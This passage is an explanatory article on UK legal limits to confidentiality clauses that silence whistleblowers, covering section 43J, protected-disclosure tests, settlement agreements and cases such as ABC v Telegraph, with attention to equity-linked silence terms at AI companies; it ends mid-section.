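# UK limits on confidentiality clauses that silence whistleblowers, and their effect on staff of AI companies

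## What are confidentiality clauses and protected disclosures?

A confidentiality clause is a contract term that forbids someone from revealing specified information. A standalone one is usually called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), but the two names are interchangeable in British employment law. Courts enforce these clauses much like other contract terms, so a worker who breaks one may have to pay damages. But section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and their employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a "protected disclosure", the legal name for most of what people call whistleblowing. More recently, Parliament has added limits on these clauses to protect victims of crime and people who speak about harassment or discrimination at work.

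AI companies with staff in the UK use confidentiality clauses too, and some of those staff hold shares or options on American-style terms that can make the equity conditional on their staying silent. How much the UK limits help them depends on what counts as a protected disclosure and which document contains the promise to stay silent.

### Where promises of silence appear

Acas, the public body that conciliates employment disputes in Great Britain, says in its guide *Using non-disclosure agreements* that a confidentiality clause can appear in an employment contract, a stand-alone document, a settlement agreement or a conciliation agreement known as a COT3. Share plans can also contain one.

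Employers have ordinary reasons for wanting such terms, such as the need to protect trade secrets, clients' identities or customers' personal data. Acas gives the example of a tech company that asks a new recruit not to pass its information to competitors. After a dispute, one or both sides may want to keep quiet about the sum paid or the events that led to it, and a worker who has lost a job may want this as much as the employer does. Some agreements also contain a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of a company or person even if it reveals no secret.

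A settlement agreement is a written contract in which a worker gives up employment claims, usually for money. According to Citizens Advice's *Making a settlement agreement with your employer*, an employer can lawfully get a worker to give up the right to go to an employment tribunal, the body that hears workplace claims, only through a settlement agreement or a COT3. The settlement agreement must cover the specific dispute and name an independent adviser who has explained its effect to the worker. The adviser must be insured and can be a lawyer, or a certified trade union official or advice worker. The adviser makes sure the worker understands the terms but does not judge whether the deal is good. Acas recommends giving the worker at least ten days to consider the offer. A worker who signs without independent advice can still bring the claim.

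A COT3 is an agreement named after an Acas form. An Acas conciliator talks to each side and writes up what they agree. Acas' *How the process works* warns that the agreement is binding as soon as they agree, even before anyone signs. According to *What is a COT3?*, a guide by the charity Working Families, it doesn't require independent legal advice, although the worker can negotiate over the clauses in the standard template. A worker can therefore accept a confidentiality clause that no lawyer has read.

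A company that pays its staff partly in equity sets out the terms in the rules of its share plan and in individual award agreements. These may contain a confidentiality clause or penalise the worker for breaching one in another document. Equity "vests" when the worker has earned it under the plan's timetable. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set in advance. A share unit is a promise to hand over a share, or its cash value, after the unit vests. Forfeiture terms cancel equity when a stated event occurs, and clawback terms require the worker to return shares or money already received.

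Suppose a company grants a researcher 4,000 share units that vest in four equal yearly parts, and the researcher leaves after two years, when a share is worth £30. The 2,000 vested units are worth £60,000. The other 2,000 lapse, which is routine and unrelated to confidentiality. But if the plan also cancels vested units for breach of a confidentiality clause, speaking out could cost the researcher £60,000. If the researcher has already sold the shares, a clawback term could let the company demand the proceeds. If the researcher instead held 2,000 vested options to buy shares at £10 each, £40,000 would be at stake, because the researcher would have to pay £20,000 for the shares.

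### The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998

The law on protected disclosures grew out of scandals and disasters in the 1980s and 1990s. In many of them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's guide *Whistleblowing in Northern Ireland* (2025), staff had known of serious irregularities but kept silent for fear of the consequences. Parliament responded with the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which inserted a new Part IVA (sections 43A to 43L) into the Employment Rights Act 1996. The new part came fully into force in July 1999. Lawyers still refer to "PIDA", but tribunals today apply the 1996 Act as since amended.

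The most important amendment, in June 2013, removed the requirement that most disclosures be made in good faith and added a public-interest test. Parliament made these changes partly because tribunals had been accepting complaints about a worker's own contract as whistleblowing. A worker who acts in bad faith, for example because of a grudge against the boss, can still make a protected disclosure, but a tribunal can reduce their compensation by up to 25%.

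### The test for a protected disclosure

First, the worker must disclose information, which means facts and not just a grievance. The leading judgment is the Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). Karen Kilraine, who managed education projects for a London council, complained in a letter of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining". As the law firm Kingsley Napley (2018) explains, the court held that this complaint contained too few facts to qualify. An allegation can still qualify if it contains enough facts, some of which can come from the context. Lord Justice Sales gave the example of a hospital worker who takes a manager to a ward, points at needles left lying about and says that the hospital is breaking health and safety rules. A disclosure can qualify even if the listener already knew the information.

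The worker must also reasonably believe that the information tends to show past, present or likely wrongdoing. A worker who had reasonable grounds for that belief can still be protected if it turns out to be mistaken, but an unsupported hunch is not enough.

Since 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The Court of Appeal considered this requirement in a case about estate agents' commission. Mr Nurmohamed, a director of a Mayfair office, had reported that the firm was understating its profits to pay its staff less, according to Employment Cases Update's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017). He had a personal stake in the matter, but so did about 100 other managers, and he won the case. Dechert's *When whistleblowing is in the public interest* explains that after this judgment a tribunal must decide whether the worker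 believed, when speaking, that the disclosure was in the public interest, and whether that belief was reasonable.

The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, published in April 2026, lists four factors that a tribunal may weigh here:

- how many people's interests the disclosure served
- how important those interests were and how badly the wrongdoing affected them
- whether the wrongdoing was deliberate
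- who the alleged wrongdoer was, since the acts of a large organisation may reach further

Mondaq's *Whistleblowing Court of Appeal gives guidance on the public interest test* calls the result a low hurdle, but says it is probably higher for people with specialist knowledge of the subject. An engineer who misreads a safety report may therefore get less latitude than a receptionist who overhears a conversation about it.

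The wrongdoing must be on a closed list in section 43B, which covers criminal offences, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, and damage to the environment. The *Employment Rights Act 2025* added sexual harassment in April 2026. Deliberate concealment of any of these also counts. The term "legal obligation" is broad, and the person in danger need not be a colleague. But conduct that is merely unwise or unethical does not qualify, even if the public would want to know about it. Wrongdoing can qualify wherever it occurs, even if foreign law governs it.

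Finally, the worker must make the disclosure to a permitted recipient, and the conditions are stricter for recipients further removed from the workplace. Only the tests above apply when a worker tells the employer, another person responsible for the wrongdoing, or a lawyer while getting legal advice. Staff of a body whose members are appointed by ministers may also tell a minister. A worker may also tell a prescribed person, which is a regulator or other recipient that ministers have named for particular matters. The government's *Whistleblowing: list of prescribed people and bodies* names Ofcom, for instance, for broadcasting malpractice. The worker must then also reasonably believe that the matter falls within the recipient's remit and that the information and any allegation are substantially true. A worker who tells a journalist, a campaign group or the public on social media must still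 reasonably believe that the information and any allegation are substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances by making the disclosure. Normally, one of three further conditions must also be met: the worker reasonably expects retaliation for telling the employer or a prescribed person; there is no prescribed person and the worker reasonably expects that telling the employer would lead to evidence being lost or concealed; or the worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing. Section 43H removes these three conditions where the failure is "exceptionally serious", a phrase Parliament did not define. Lewis Silkin comments that workers who go directly to the press will rarely have protection.

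Two kinds of disclosure do not qualify for protection, whoever receives them. The first is one that is a crime to make, as it might be for a civil servant who breaches the Official Secrets Act. The second is a disclosure of legally privileged information by a lawyer, or by anyone else who received it while giving or getting legal advice.

Who receives a disclosure can thus decide whether a confidentiality clause binds the worker. A memo about a safety failure may be a protected disclosure if the worker sends it to a regulator, but an ordinary breach of contract if the same worker posts it online. Purpose also matters. In an example from Acas, an employer whose worker has signed an NDA covering its emissions data cannot prevent the worker from whistleblowing about the data, but can sue if the worker sells it to a competitor. Workers have to decide whether to disclose without being certain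 that the law protects them, because, as the government's *Whistleblowing: for prescribed persons* (2026) acknowledges, only an employment tribunal can determine whether a complaint was a whistleblowing disclosure.

### Who has protection, and against what

Part IVA protects "workers". Section 230 of the 1996 Act, in *Part XIV Interpretation*, defines a worker as either an employee, who works under a contract of employment, or someone who has contracted to do work personally for another party that is not a client or customer of that person's own business. For whistleblowing, section 43K extends the definition to most agency workers and many trainees. Former workers are also covered. People who are genuinely self-employed, volunteers and non-executive directors are unlikely to be protected, according to the *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*.

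A worker who has made a protected disclosure has the right not to suffer a "detriment", meaning worse treatment, because of it. Acas' examples include bullying, a cut in hours and a missed promotion. Section 47B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 covers acts by the employer, by its agents and by fellow workers in the course of their employment. The employer is liable for what those fellow workers do, even if it didn't know about it, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent such conduct. A separate rule makes an employee's dismissal automatically unfair if the protected disclosure was the main reason for it. A worker who is not an employee can instead claim that losing the contract was a detriment.

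These rights apply from the first day of work, and compensation for employees has no fixed cap. An employee who has lost their job can also ask the tribunal for interim relief, which keeps their salary going until the final hearing.

### Which parts of the UK the rules cover

Part IVA, including section 43J, covers Great Britain (England, Wales and Scotland), as do the provisions on harassment and discrimination that the Employment Rights Act 2025 adds to the 1996 Act. The rule for victims of crime, which began with the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024, covers only England and Wales. A further ban on universities using NDAs to hide sexual misconduct, bullying or harassment covers only England.

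Northern Ireland has a parallel law. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Northern Ireland) Order 1998* inserted Articles 67A onwards into the Employment Rights (Northern Ireland) Order 1996, and these define a protected disclosure on the same pattern as the British Act. The Labour Relations Agency's *Employment Act (Northern Ireland) 2016 (Commencement No. 1) Order (Northern Ireland) 2017* records that the public-interest test reached Northern Ireland only in October 2017. Great Britain had adopted the test more than four years earlier, and the 2026 addition of sexual harassment to the list changed only the British Act. A worker in Belfast therefore has to check the Northern Ireland text, even where the British rule looks the same.

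## What does section 43J make void?

Section 43J(1) makes a term void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and subsection (2) sets out which agreements the rule covers. In a House of Lords committee debate, the minister Lord Haskel said the section was there to prevent employers from placing "gagging" restraints on employees (Hansard, *HL Deb 05 June 1998 vol 590 cc611-39*, 1998). He did not explain how far the rule went, and the courts have said little about it since, so its scope has to be worked out mostly from the wording.

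### The wording, phrase by phrase

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* applies to "any provision". Although its heading is "Contractual duties of confidentiality", its text isn't limited to confidentiality clauses. A ban on criticising the company or on contacting a regulator is also a provision.

A "void" term has no legal effect. The worker doesn't have to ask a court to cancel it first, and the employer cannot get damages or a court order for breach of it. The term is void even if the worker signed willingly or was paid to sign. Section 43J gives courts no discretion, so a court that finds a disclosure unprotected cannot use the section to help the worker, however harsh the clause is. In May 2025 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have given courts express discretion to void non-disclosure clauses in employment contracts (Jenny Jones, *Employment Rights Bill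 Committee Stage Day 4*, 2025).

Section 43J does not penalise an employer for writing a void term, or require the employer to tell the worker that it is void. An employer who asks for total silence therefore risks little under this section beyond being unable to enforce part of the promise.

The words "in so far as" mean that a clause can be void in some situations and still binding in others. Suppose an engineer at a robotics company has signed a contract that says, "The Employee must not tell anyone about the Company's products, tests or staff." The engineer finds that managers have switched off the emergency stops on the test robots to save time, although people work beside the robots. Whether the clause binds the engineer depends on what the engineer reveals and to whom.

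| What the engineer does | Is it a protected disclosure? | Effect of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the emergency stops to the company's safety director | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes that people are in danger and that the report is in the public interest | Void |
| Reports them to the Health and Safety Executive | Yes, if the engineer also reasonably believes that the report is substantially true and within the regulator's remit | Void |
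| Tells a journalist after the company has ignored the report | Perhaps; a tribunal would also ask whether going to the press was reasonable | Uncertain |
| Tells a journalist first, with no fear of retaliation or a cover-up | Probably not, unless the failure is exceptionally serious | Probably binding |
| Sends the robots' motor designs to a competitor | No | Binding |

The clause stays in the contract and nobody has to rewrite it, so an employer can keep its legitimate secrets even if it drafted the clause too broadly. But a worker who reads the contract sees the ban and not the legal limit on it.

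To "purport" to do something is to claim to do it, so the test is what the term would forbid if it were valid. The robotics company's clause never mentions whistleblowing, but "anyone" includes the regulator, so the clause purports to preclude a report to the regulator. If the company had added a carve-out for protected disclosures, section 43J would have nothing to void. "Preclude" plainly covers a ban, but it is harder to apply to a term that allows a disclosure while making it slower, riskier or less convincing.

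Finally, the term must be in an "agreement between a worker and his employer", which subsection (2) extends to agreements other than the worker's contract. This covers stand-alone NDAs, settlement agreements and COT3s. The subsection expressly includes agreements not to bring or continue legal proceedings, which confirms that an employer can't avoid the rule by putting the confidentiality clause in a settlement. A promise to somebody other than the employer, such as a client or an investor, falls outside the ordinary meaning of the words. This is a difficulty for staff whose shares come from a parent company, because their share agreement may not be with their employer.

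### Why the worker has to predict the ruling

Section 43J helps a worker only if the disclosure is protected, and a tribunal decides that after the worker has already spoken.

Peers raised this problem while debating the bill. At the second reading, in Hansard's *HL Deb 11 May 1998 vol 589 cc888-904* (1998), Lord McCarthy asked how the average worker could know that a matter was "exceptionally serious" and not just serious. In the June committee debate he said it was "almost impossible to know in advance what is exceptional". Lord Borrie, the bill's sponsor in the Lords, had accepted that ordinary workers would need some help to interpret it. Lord Haskel promised guidance, but guidance cannot settle a question that depends on the facts of each case.

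*Whistleblowing and gagging clauses* (Pyper, 2016), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes a 2001 tribunal case that shows how many facts can matter. A ward manager called Kay had complained internally about a shortage of beds for elderly patients. When the problem got worse, Kay wrote a satirical open letter to the Prime Minister for the local paper, and the NHS trust issued a final written warning. Kay won. The tribunal's reasons included that the public concern was serious, that Kay could not reasonably expect the trust to act, and that Kay didn't know about the trust's whistleblowing policy. Someone who had read the policy could therefore have had a weaker case for writing the same letter.

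The risk is much smaller for a worker who tells the employer, a lawyer or the right regulator, because these routes have fewer conditions. An employer can still contest nearly every disclosure, though. Sara Ajaz, a hospital doctor, relied on nine disclosures in a claim against her NHS trust, and the trust disputed that eight of them were protected.

Mistakes are also riskier for the worker than for the employer. A worker whose disclosure turns out to be unprotected has broken the contract, and Pyper notes that a breach of confidence can justify dismissal. Section 43J gives the worker no compensation if an employer wrongly insists that a clause is binding.

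In 1998 Lord Wedderburn tried to close part of this gap with amendments to protect workers who attempted or intended to make a disclosure, and those whom an employer merely threatened. Lord Haskel opposed them. He thought that a threat could already count as a detriment and that section 43J dealt with gagging, and he feared that workers might use the threat of disclosure as a bargaining tool. Lord Wedderburn withdrew the amendments. A manager can therefore still use a void clause to deter a worker from going to the regulator, and the worker may then have no protected disclosure on which to base a claim.

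### The one clear appellate ruling

There is very little case law on section 43J. The clearest appellate decision is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Sara Ajaz v Homerton University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2023), which concerned a worker's right to rely on old disclosures, not a ban on new ones.

Dr Ajaz claimed in 2017 that the trust had mistreated her because of disclosures she had made between 2011 and 2016. She settled the claim in February 2018 through a COT3 and stayed in her job. The agreement included a plan for her return to clinical practice. In 2021 she brought two new claims, alleging among other things that three consultants had refused to help with her retraining because of the original disclosures.

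The trust replied that Dr Ajaz had promised in the COT3 not to "reactivate" the issues in her first claim. One of those issues was whether her disclosures were protected. She argued that if the COT3 stopped her from raising that issue again, section 43J made it void, because it would treat her disclosures as though she had never made them and prevent her from repeating them.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed. In its view, the COT3 had settled a dispute about the past and had not stopped her from speaking. She could make new disclosures and repeat the old ones. If a later claim based on the old ones failed, it would be because she had agreed to settle the dispute about their status. The COT3 also had a carve-out preserving her rights under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, and the tribunal read this as confirming that she could make further disclosures.

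On this reading, a term "precludes" a disclosure only if it stops the worker from making it, not if it removes the legal remedies that make disclosing safer. Dr Ajaz's lawyer objected that an employer could then punish a worker for old disclosures with impunity. This is a serious objection, since few people will repeat a warning if they have no remedy for being punished. But the wording of section 43J supports the tribunal, because it voids terms that preclude "making a protected disclosure", and a waiver of claims doesn't do that. Lydia Octon-Burke of the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner takes the same view in *Darlington v London Borough Of Islington* (2026), a comment on a later case about a waiver of future claims.

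### Terms that hinder without forbidding

No appellate court appears to have ruled on whether section 43J voids a non-disparagement clause, a duty to tell the employer first, a warranty that the worker knows of no wrongdoing, or a duty to hand over documents. The section's wording is clearer on some of these than on others.

A **non-disparagement clause** is the easiest case, because nearly every report of wrongdoing makes someone look bad. A promise never to criticise the company would, if valid, forbid many protected disclosures, so it should be void to that extent. It would still bind a former employee who calls the company's leaders reckless in a blog post but gives no facts, because an opinion of that kind is not a disclosure of information. According to Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026), the newer restrictions on NDAs about harassment and discrimination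 will apply to all forms of confidentiality clause, including non-disparagement clauses. Section 43J doesn't list types of clause, but "any provision" should be wide enough to cover non-disparagement.

A **duty to tell the employer first** is more debatable. The Act doesn't require workers to tell their employer before they tell a prescribed person. If the robotics engineer goes straight to the Health and Safety Executive, that report can be a protected disclosure, but the clause would make it a breach of contract. The clause therefore precludes a disclosure that the Act protects, even if it allows a similar one later. An employer could reply that the clause only affects timing, because the worker can still go to the regulator afterwards, and that Parliament wanted workers to raise concerns internally, which is true. The argument against the clause still seems better, especially where a delay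 would give managers time to destroy evidence. It is weaker against a clause that only requires the worker to inform the employer after speaking to a regulator, because that clause doesn't forbid any disclosure, though it might frighten people out of making one.

These arguments would be easier to make under Irish law. Section 23 of the Irish Act, reproduced in the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), voids any term that purports "to prohibit or restrict" protected disclosures, and a duty to give notice easily counts as a restriction. Section 23 also voids terms that bar a person from bringing proceedings under the Act. Section 43J applies to agreements that contain such terms, but it voids the terms only in so far as they purport to preclude a protected disclosure.

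A **warranty** is a statement that the signer promises is true. A departing worker might warrant that they know of no wrongdoing at the company. Section 43J may not apply to this warranty, because it doesn't expressly forbid anything. But if the worker does know of wrongdoing and later reports it, the employer can claim damages for a false warranty, or use the warranty as evidence that the worker didn't believe the allegation. The worker could answer that a term making workers liable for what a protected disclosure reveals in effect bans the disclosure. That argument is plausible but untested. Dr Ajaz's COT3 contained a narrower warranty, that she knew of no other facts that might give her a claim against the trust. The Employment Appeal Tribunal called it "boilerplate", but nobody had asked it to decide whether section 43J made that warranty void.

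A **duty to hand over documents** on leaving will usually survive, because the worker can still describe from memory what they contained. The duty can still have a large practical effect, since a regulator may find a recollection less convincing than a test log. But the term should be void to the extent that it would forbid a worker from giving a regulator a copy that forms part of a protected disclosure, because it would then preclude the disclosure itself. Section 43J deals only with the contract. It gives no general right to copy files, and a disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime. Lord Nolan told the Lords in June 1998 that an employer who relied on this exception would have to prove the crime to the criminal standard, and Lord Borrie agreed. That would help a worker whose employer makes a vague accusation of data theft, although two peers' view in a debate does not bind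 a tribunal.

A term can also penalise a worker for speaking, for example by cancelling their shares. As with the warranty, it is unclear whether such a term "precludes" disclosure, but more money is at stake.

### When the disclosure is not protected

If a disclosure fails the statutory tests, section 43J does not make the clause void. But the clause may still be unenforceable under common law, the law judges have developed through their decisions. Courts limited employers' power to enforce secrecy long before 1998.

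The traditional rule is that a duty of confidence does not protect "iniquity", an old word for serious wrongdoing. It goes back to *Gartside v Outram* (1856), in which a firm of wool brokers tried to stop a former clerk from revealing its dealings. The clerk said that the firm had defrauded its customers, and the judge held that this would be a defence if he could prove it. Later courts extended the rule. In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1968), a laundry company's former sales manager had gone to a newspaper about alleged price-fixing, and Lord Denning said that the rule covered any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985), the Court of Appeal allowed a newspaper to use leaked documents that cast doubt on a breath-testing machine used by the police. The court did not require wrongdoing by the manufacturer, because drivers risked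 wrongful conviction if the machine was inaccurate.

Who receives a disclosure matters at common law too. Pyper cites *Re a Company's Application* (1989), in which an employer failed to get an injunction (a court order) stopping an employee from disclosing its regulatory failings. Telling a regulator, who can investigate in private, is easier to justify than telling the public.

Lord Haskel told the House of Lords in May 1998 that a protected disclosure would probably also pass the common-law public-interest test, so the worker would not be liable for breach of confidence. The common-law defence can also help people outside the Act, such as a self-employed consultant or a newspaper that has received a leak. But as Pyper points out, it is only a defence to a claim for breach of confidence. It doesn't protect an employee from dismissal or other mistreatment, so a worker could defeat the employer's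 lawsuit and still have no whistleblowing claim over losing their job.

Modern courts apply a proportionality test, asking whether breaching the duty of confidence is in the public interest in all the circumstances. Serious wrongdoing weighs heavily in favour of disclosure, and an express promise of silence weighs against it. The Court of Appeal weighed the two in a case about the retail tycoon Sir Philip Green.

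### ABC v Telegraph Media Group

On 16 July 2018 Daniel Foggo, a journalist at the *Daily Telegraph*, emailed Green and his company Arcadia. According to the High Court's *Arcadia Group Limited v Telegraph Media Group Limited* (2019), Foggo said the paper was preparing an article about alleged misconduct covered by NDAs, named five complainants and asked for answers by 4pm the next day. Green, Arcadia and its subsidiary Topshop/Topman went to court instead. The court gave them anonymity, so the case became *ABC v Telegraph Media Group*.

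The five complainants were employees who had accused Green of what the Court of Appeal called "discreditable conduct". Three of them had brought employment tribunal claims, according to 5RB's *ABC v Telegraph*, a report by the barristers' chambers that represented both sides. All five complaints ended in settlement agreements. The employees received substantial payments, and both sides promised to keep the complaints and the terms confidential. Each employee had independent legal advice.

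The agreements also allowed the employees to make legitimate disclosures, including reports of crimes. Wiggin's *Court of Appeal prevents The Daily Telegraph newspaper from publishing confidential information* adds that they could go to regulatory and statutory bodies. These exceptions did not cover giving the story to a newspaper.

The claimants wanted an interim injunction to stop the *Telegraph* from publishing before trial. Section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes such orders harder to get, because the applicant must normally show that it is "likely" to establish at trial that publication should not be allowed. The law firm Stewarts says this requires more than a real prospect of success, but not always a chance above 50%. A court can accept a lower likelihood if publication would do very serious harm before the trial.

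Mr Justice Haddon-Cave refused the injunction. He found that the allegations were reasonably credible, that much of the information was already public and that the claimants hadn't shown the leak breached the NDAs. In any case, he thought the public interest in publication outweighed any confidentiality.

On 23 October 2018 three Court of Appeal judges unanimously reversed his decision. They thought that people who had signed the NDAs, or colleagues who knew of the agreements, had probably given the paper much of its information in breach of confidence, and that the paper had probably known this. The most serious allegations were not yet public. Green's side had denied them, and no tribunal had ruled on them because the claims had settled. The NDAs also bound the companies, which would have made it hard for them to answer the story in the press.

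The court mainly criticised Haddon-Cave for ignoring the "important and legitimate role played by non-disclosure agreements" in settling disputes, as quoted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Philip Green and non-disclosure agreements* (2018). It accepted that misconduct at work and the use of NDAs to gag victims were matters of real public concern, but it saw no evidence that Arcadia had obtained these agreements through bullying or undue pressure. Employees might want privacy as much as the employer did, and two of the five supported the injunction. One other did not, according to Fieldfisher's *ABC & Ors v Telegraph Media Group*.

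The judges relied heavily on *Mionis v Democratic Press* (2017), in which a businessman had settled a libel claim against a Greek newspaper in return for its promise not to write about him. The High Court later summarised their reasoning: a court should give considerable weight to the fact that someone has "bargained away the right to disclose information", and that disclosure would deprive the other side of what it had been promised. The Court of Appeal concluded that a public-interest defence was unlikely to succeed at trial and that publication might do immediate and irreversible harm. It barred the *Telegraph* from revealing the individual allegations or the negotiation and terms of the settlements, and ordered a speedy trial.

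Because the carve-outs in this case left employees free to go to the authorities, they made it harder to argue that the public interest required a newspaper story. An employer who wants an NDA to hold up against the press therefore has a reason to include them. This reasoning has less force for a standard clause in an employment contract. The Arcadia agreements got much of their weight from the involvement of lawyers, the existence of a dispute and the separate payment, all of which may be absent when a new recruit signs a contract.

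Within days of the injunction, Lord Hain, a Labour peer, named Green in the House of Lords. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, so Hain could not be held liable. He said that the allegations were "serious and repeated" and that he felt a duty to name Green. Critics called this constitutionally improper because three judges had just heard the evidence and ordered anonymity. Newspapers reported the name widely, and the parties agreed to end the anonymity orders. The injunction still covered the details of the allegations, which Hain had not revealed.

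Both sides then prepared for a trial due to start on 4 February 2019. The claimants demanded to know the *Telegraph*'s sources and sought damages for the publicity that followed Hain's speech, alleging that the paper had helped to supply him with the name. The paper denied responsibility. In January Mr Justice Warby declined to order the paper to reveal its sources, after it had conceded that the information came to it in breach of confidence. He thought the claimants had "a fairly strong argument" that a colleague who knew about an NDA could owe as weighty a duty as the person who signed it. He also approved budgets of about £541,000 for the claimants and £495,000 for the paper, covering only the remaining stages.

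Arcadia dropped the case shortly before the trial, calling it "pointless" now that Parliament had heard Green's name, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph to report details of allegations against Topshop boss Sir Philip Green* (2019). On 8 February Warby allowed the claimants to discontinue the case. The *Telegraph* had asked for conditions limiting further lawsuits and complained about letters Arcadia's solicitors had apparently sent to third parties. Wiggin reports that Warby did not consider the letters oppressive and imposed no extra conditions.

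The injunction ended with the case, and the *Telegraph* immediately published allegations that Green had subjected five people to racial, physical and sexual abuse. Inforrm's *Law and media round up 11 February 2019* (2019) put the claimants' reported legal bill at £3 million. The Court of Appeal had left the "important and difficult policy considerations" about NDAs for the trial, which never took place, so no judge gave a final ruling on them or on whether the allegations were true.

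## Can a whistleblower sign away the right to sue?

A worker who settles a dispute often promises both to keep quiet and to drop any legal claims. Section 43J voids the promise of silence to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. The promise not to sue is usually valid if the parties settle in a way that section 203 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 allows. A whistleblower can therefore take money to drop a claim and still report the same wrongdoing to a regulator. But the Employment Appeal Tribunal has twice held that a settlement stopped a whistleblower from suing over retaliation that had not yet happened when they signed.

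### What section 203 requires

Section 203(1) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids any term that purports to exclude or limit the Act, or to prevent someone from bringing a tribunal claim under it. Lord Justice Mummery explained in the Court of Appeal case *Hinton v University of East London* (2005) that without this rule, an employer could put a general waiver in every new recruit's contract and remove the Act's protections "at the stroke of a pen".

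If the rule had no exceptions, employers would have little reason to pay workers to settle, because they couldn't enforce a worker's promise to drop the claim. Section 203(2) therefore allows workers to give up tribunal proceedings through a settlement agreement that meets six conditions. An insured, independent adviser must have advised the worker, and the agreement must be in writing, relate to "the particular proceedings", identify the adviser and state that it satisfies the conditions.

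The adviser cannot work for the employer or an associated employer, or act for either in the matter, so a lawyer who works for the employer's parent company is ruled out. A promise to take disputes to arbitration counts as a valid settlement only if it uses an official scheme, so a private arbitration clause in an employment contract cannot keep a whistleblowing claim out of a tribunal.

A separate exception applies to COT3s where an Acas conciliator has taken action under the Employment Tribunals Act 1996. None of the six conditions has to be met, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal confirmed in Dr Ajaz's case that the agreement doesn't have to relate to particular proceedings. A worker can therefore give up more through a COT3 than through a settlement agreement, and with less advice.

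### Settling the claim without buying silence

The ban on gagging terms in section 43J does not void a whistleblower's promise not to sue, even though subsection (2) applies the ban to "an agreement to refrain from instituting or continuing any proceedings" (*Part IVA Protected disclosures*, 2024). Subsection (2) only identifies the agreements that the section covers, and subsection (1) voids only the gagging terms in them. If section 43J also voided the promise not to sue, nobody could settle a whistleblowing claim, but section 203 lets people settle "proceedings under this Act" and makes no exception for whistleblowers.

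Meeting the six conditions doesn't rescue a gagging term, because the exceptions in section 203(2) disapply only section 203(1).

Suppose the company denies a promotion to the robotics engineer who reported that managers had switched off the emergency stops, and the engineer claims retaliation. The company pays £30,000 to settle, and the engineer promises to drop the claim and never to mention the emergency stops again. The engineer can't then bring a tribunal claim over the promotion, but can still tell the Health and Safety Executive about the emergency stops if that report meets the tests for a protected disclosure.

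### Hinton and the general waiver

Dr David Hinton, a principal lecturer, took early retirement from the University of East London in July 2003. He alleged that the university had mistreated him for disclosing financial and procedural irregularities between 1999 and 2001, and his advisers raised this before he signed a settlement. The agreement covered "all claims in all jurisdictions" and then listed 11 kinds of claim, but did not list whistleblowing. He later brought a claim for whistleblowing detriment under section 47B.

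The employment tribunal let Dr Hinton proceed, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled for the university. The Court of Appeal then sided with Dr Hinton. It accepted that the waiver's general words were wide enough to cover his claim under ordinary contract law. But they did not relate to "the particular proceedings", so section 203 made the waiver void for that claim.

In Lady Justice Smith's view, a settlement agreement must name the type of claim, such as "unfair dismissal", or the section of the statute behind it. References to "all statutory rights" or to the whole 1996 Act are too vague. The university had reasonably argued for a looser test, because the Act says that an agreement must "identify" the adviser but only "relate to" the proceedings. She saw some force in this, but thought it would defeat the purpose of section 203, which is to stop people from signing away rights without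 understanding what they are doing. She and Mummery also recommended a short description of the facts, and she discouraged lawyers from listing every employment right.

That protection is modest. The university could have barred Dr Hinton's claim by adding "section 47B" to its list.

### Bathgate and claims that do not exist yet

Dr Hinton's claim concerned events before he signed. For years afterwards, some lawyers believed that a settlement agreement could not cover later events. In Parklane Plowden's *Bathgate v Technip*, a barrister recalled confidently telling an audience this in 2006.

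The Scottish case that changed this concerned Charles Bathgate, a ship's chief officer who took voluntary redundancy and signed a settlement agreement waiving a list of claims that included age discrimination. According to Lewis Silkin's *Settlement agreements can settle future employment claims*, the employer decided after he had signed not to make one of the expected payments to officers over 60. He then sued for age discrimination.

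The Employment Appeal Tribunal allowed his claim. Lord Summers thought that the words "the particular complaint" in the Equality Act 2010 implied a complaint that already existed, or at least circumstances that could give rise to one. In his view, a long list of section numbers, like a blanket waiver, did little to protect the person signing. But in December 2023 the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, reversed his decision. It held that the agreement had to identify the type of claim clearly, but that nothing in the Act required the events to have happened already. It also thought it would be strange if a worker could waive future claims in a COT3 without legal advice, but not in a settlement agreement after taking advice.

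In *Mr Ian Clifford v IBM United Kingdom Ltd* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal adopted the same rule in England and applied it to someone who had kept his job. Clifford had been off sick since 2008. In 2013 he settled a grievance in return for a place on a plan that paid 75% of his target earnings, less a state benefit. Nine years later he claimed that the lack of pay rises on the plan was disability discrimination. The waiver in his settlement covered claims connected with his move to the plan, so he could not sue. Lewis Silkin (2024) pointed out that this ruling binds tribunals in England and Wales, whereas the Scottish one was only persuasive there.

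Both cases applied the Equality Act, and neither concerned whistleblowing. But the judge in *Clifford* treated the Act's wording as materially the same as section 203's, so a settlement agreement that clearly waives future section 47B claims is probably valid too. Lewis Silkin also asks whether an employee could sign such an agreement at the start of a job. The Court of Session said that a contract of employment could not waive future rights, but it didn't consider a separate agreement signed on the first day with proper advice. Mummery's concern about new recruits is a strong argument against allowing one.

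### Ajaz, Darlington and a second punishment

The problem is more serious with COT3s, because only the wording of the agreement limits what the worker gives up. Courts require very clear words before they accept that someone has given up an unknown future claim, but in both recent whistleblowing cases the judges thought the words were clear enough.

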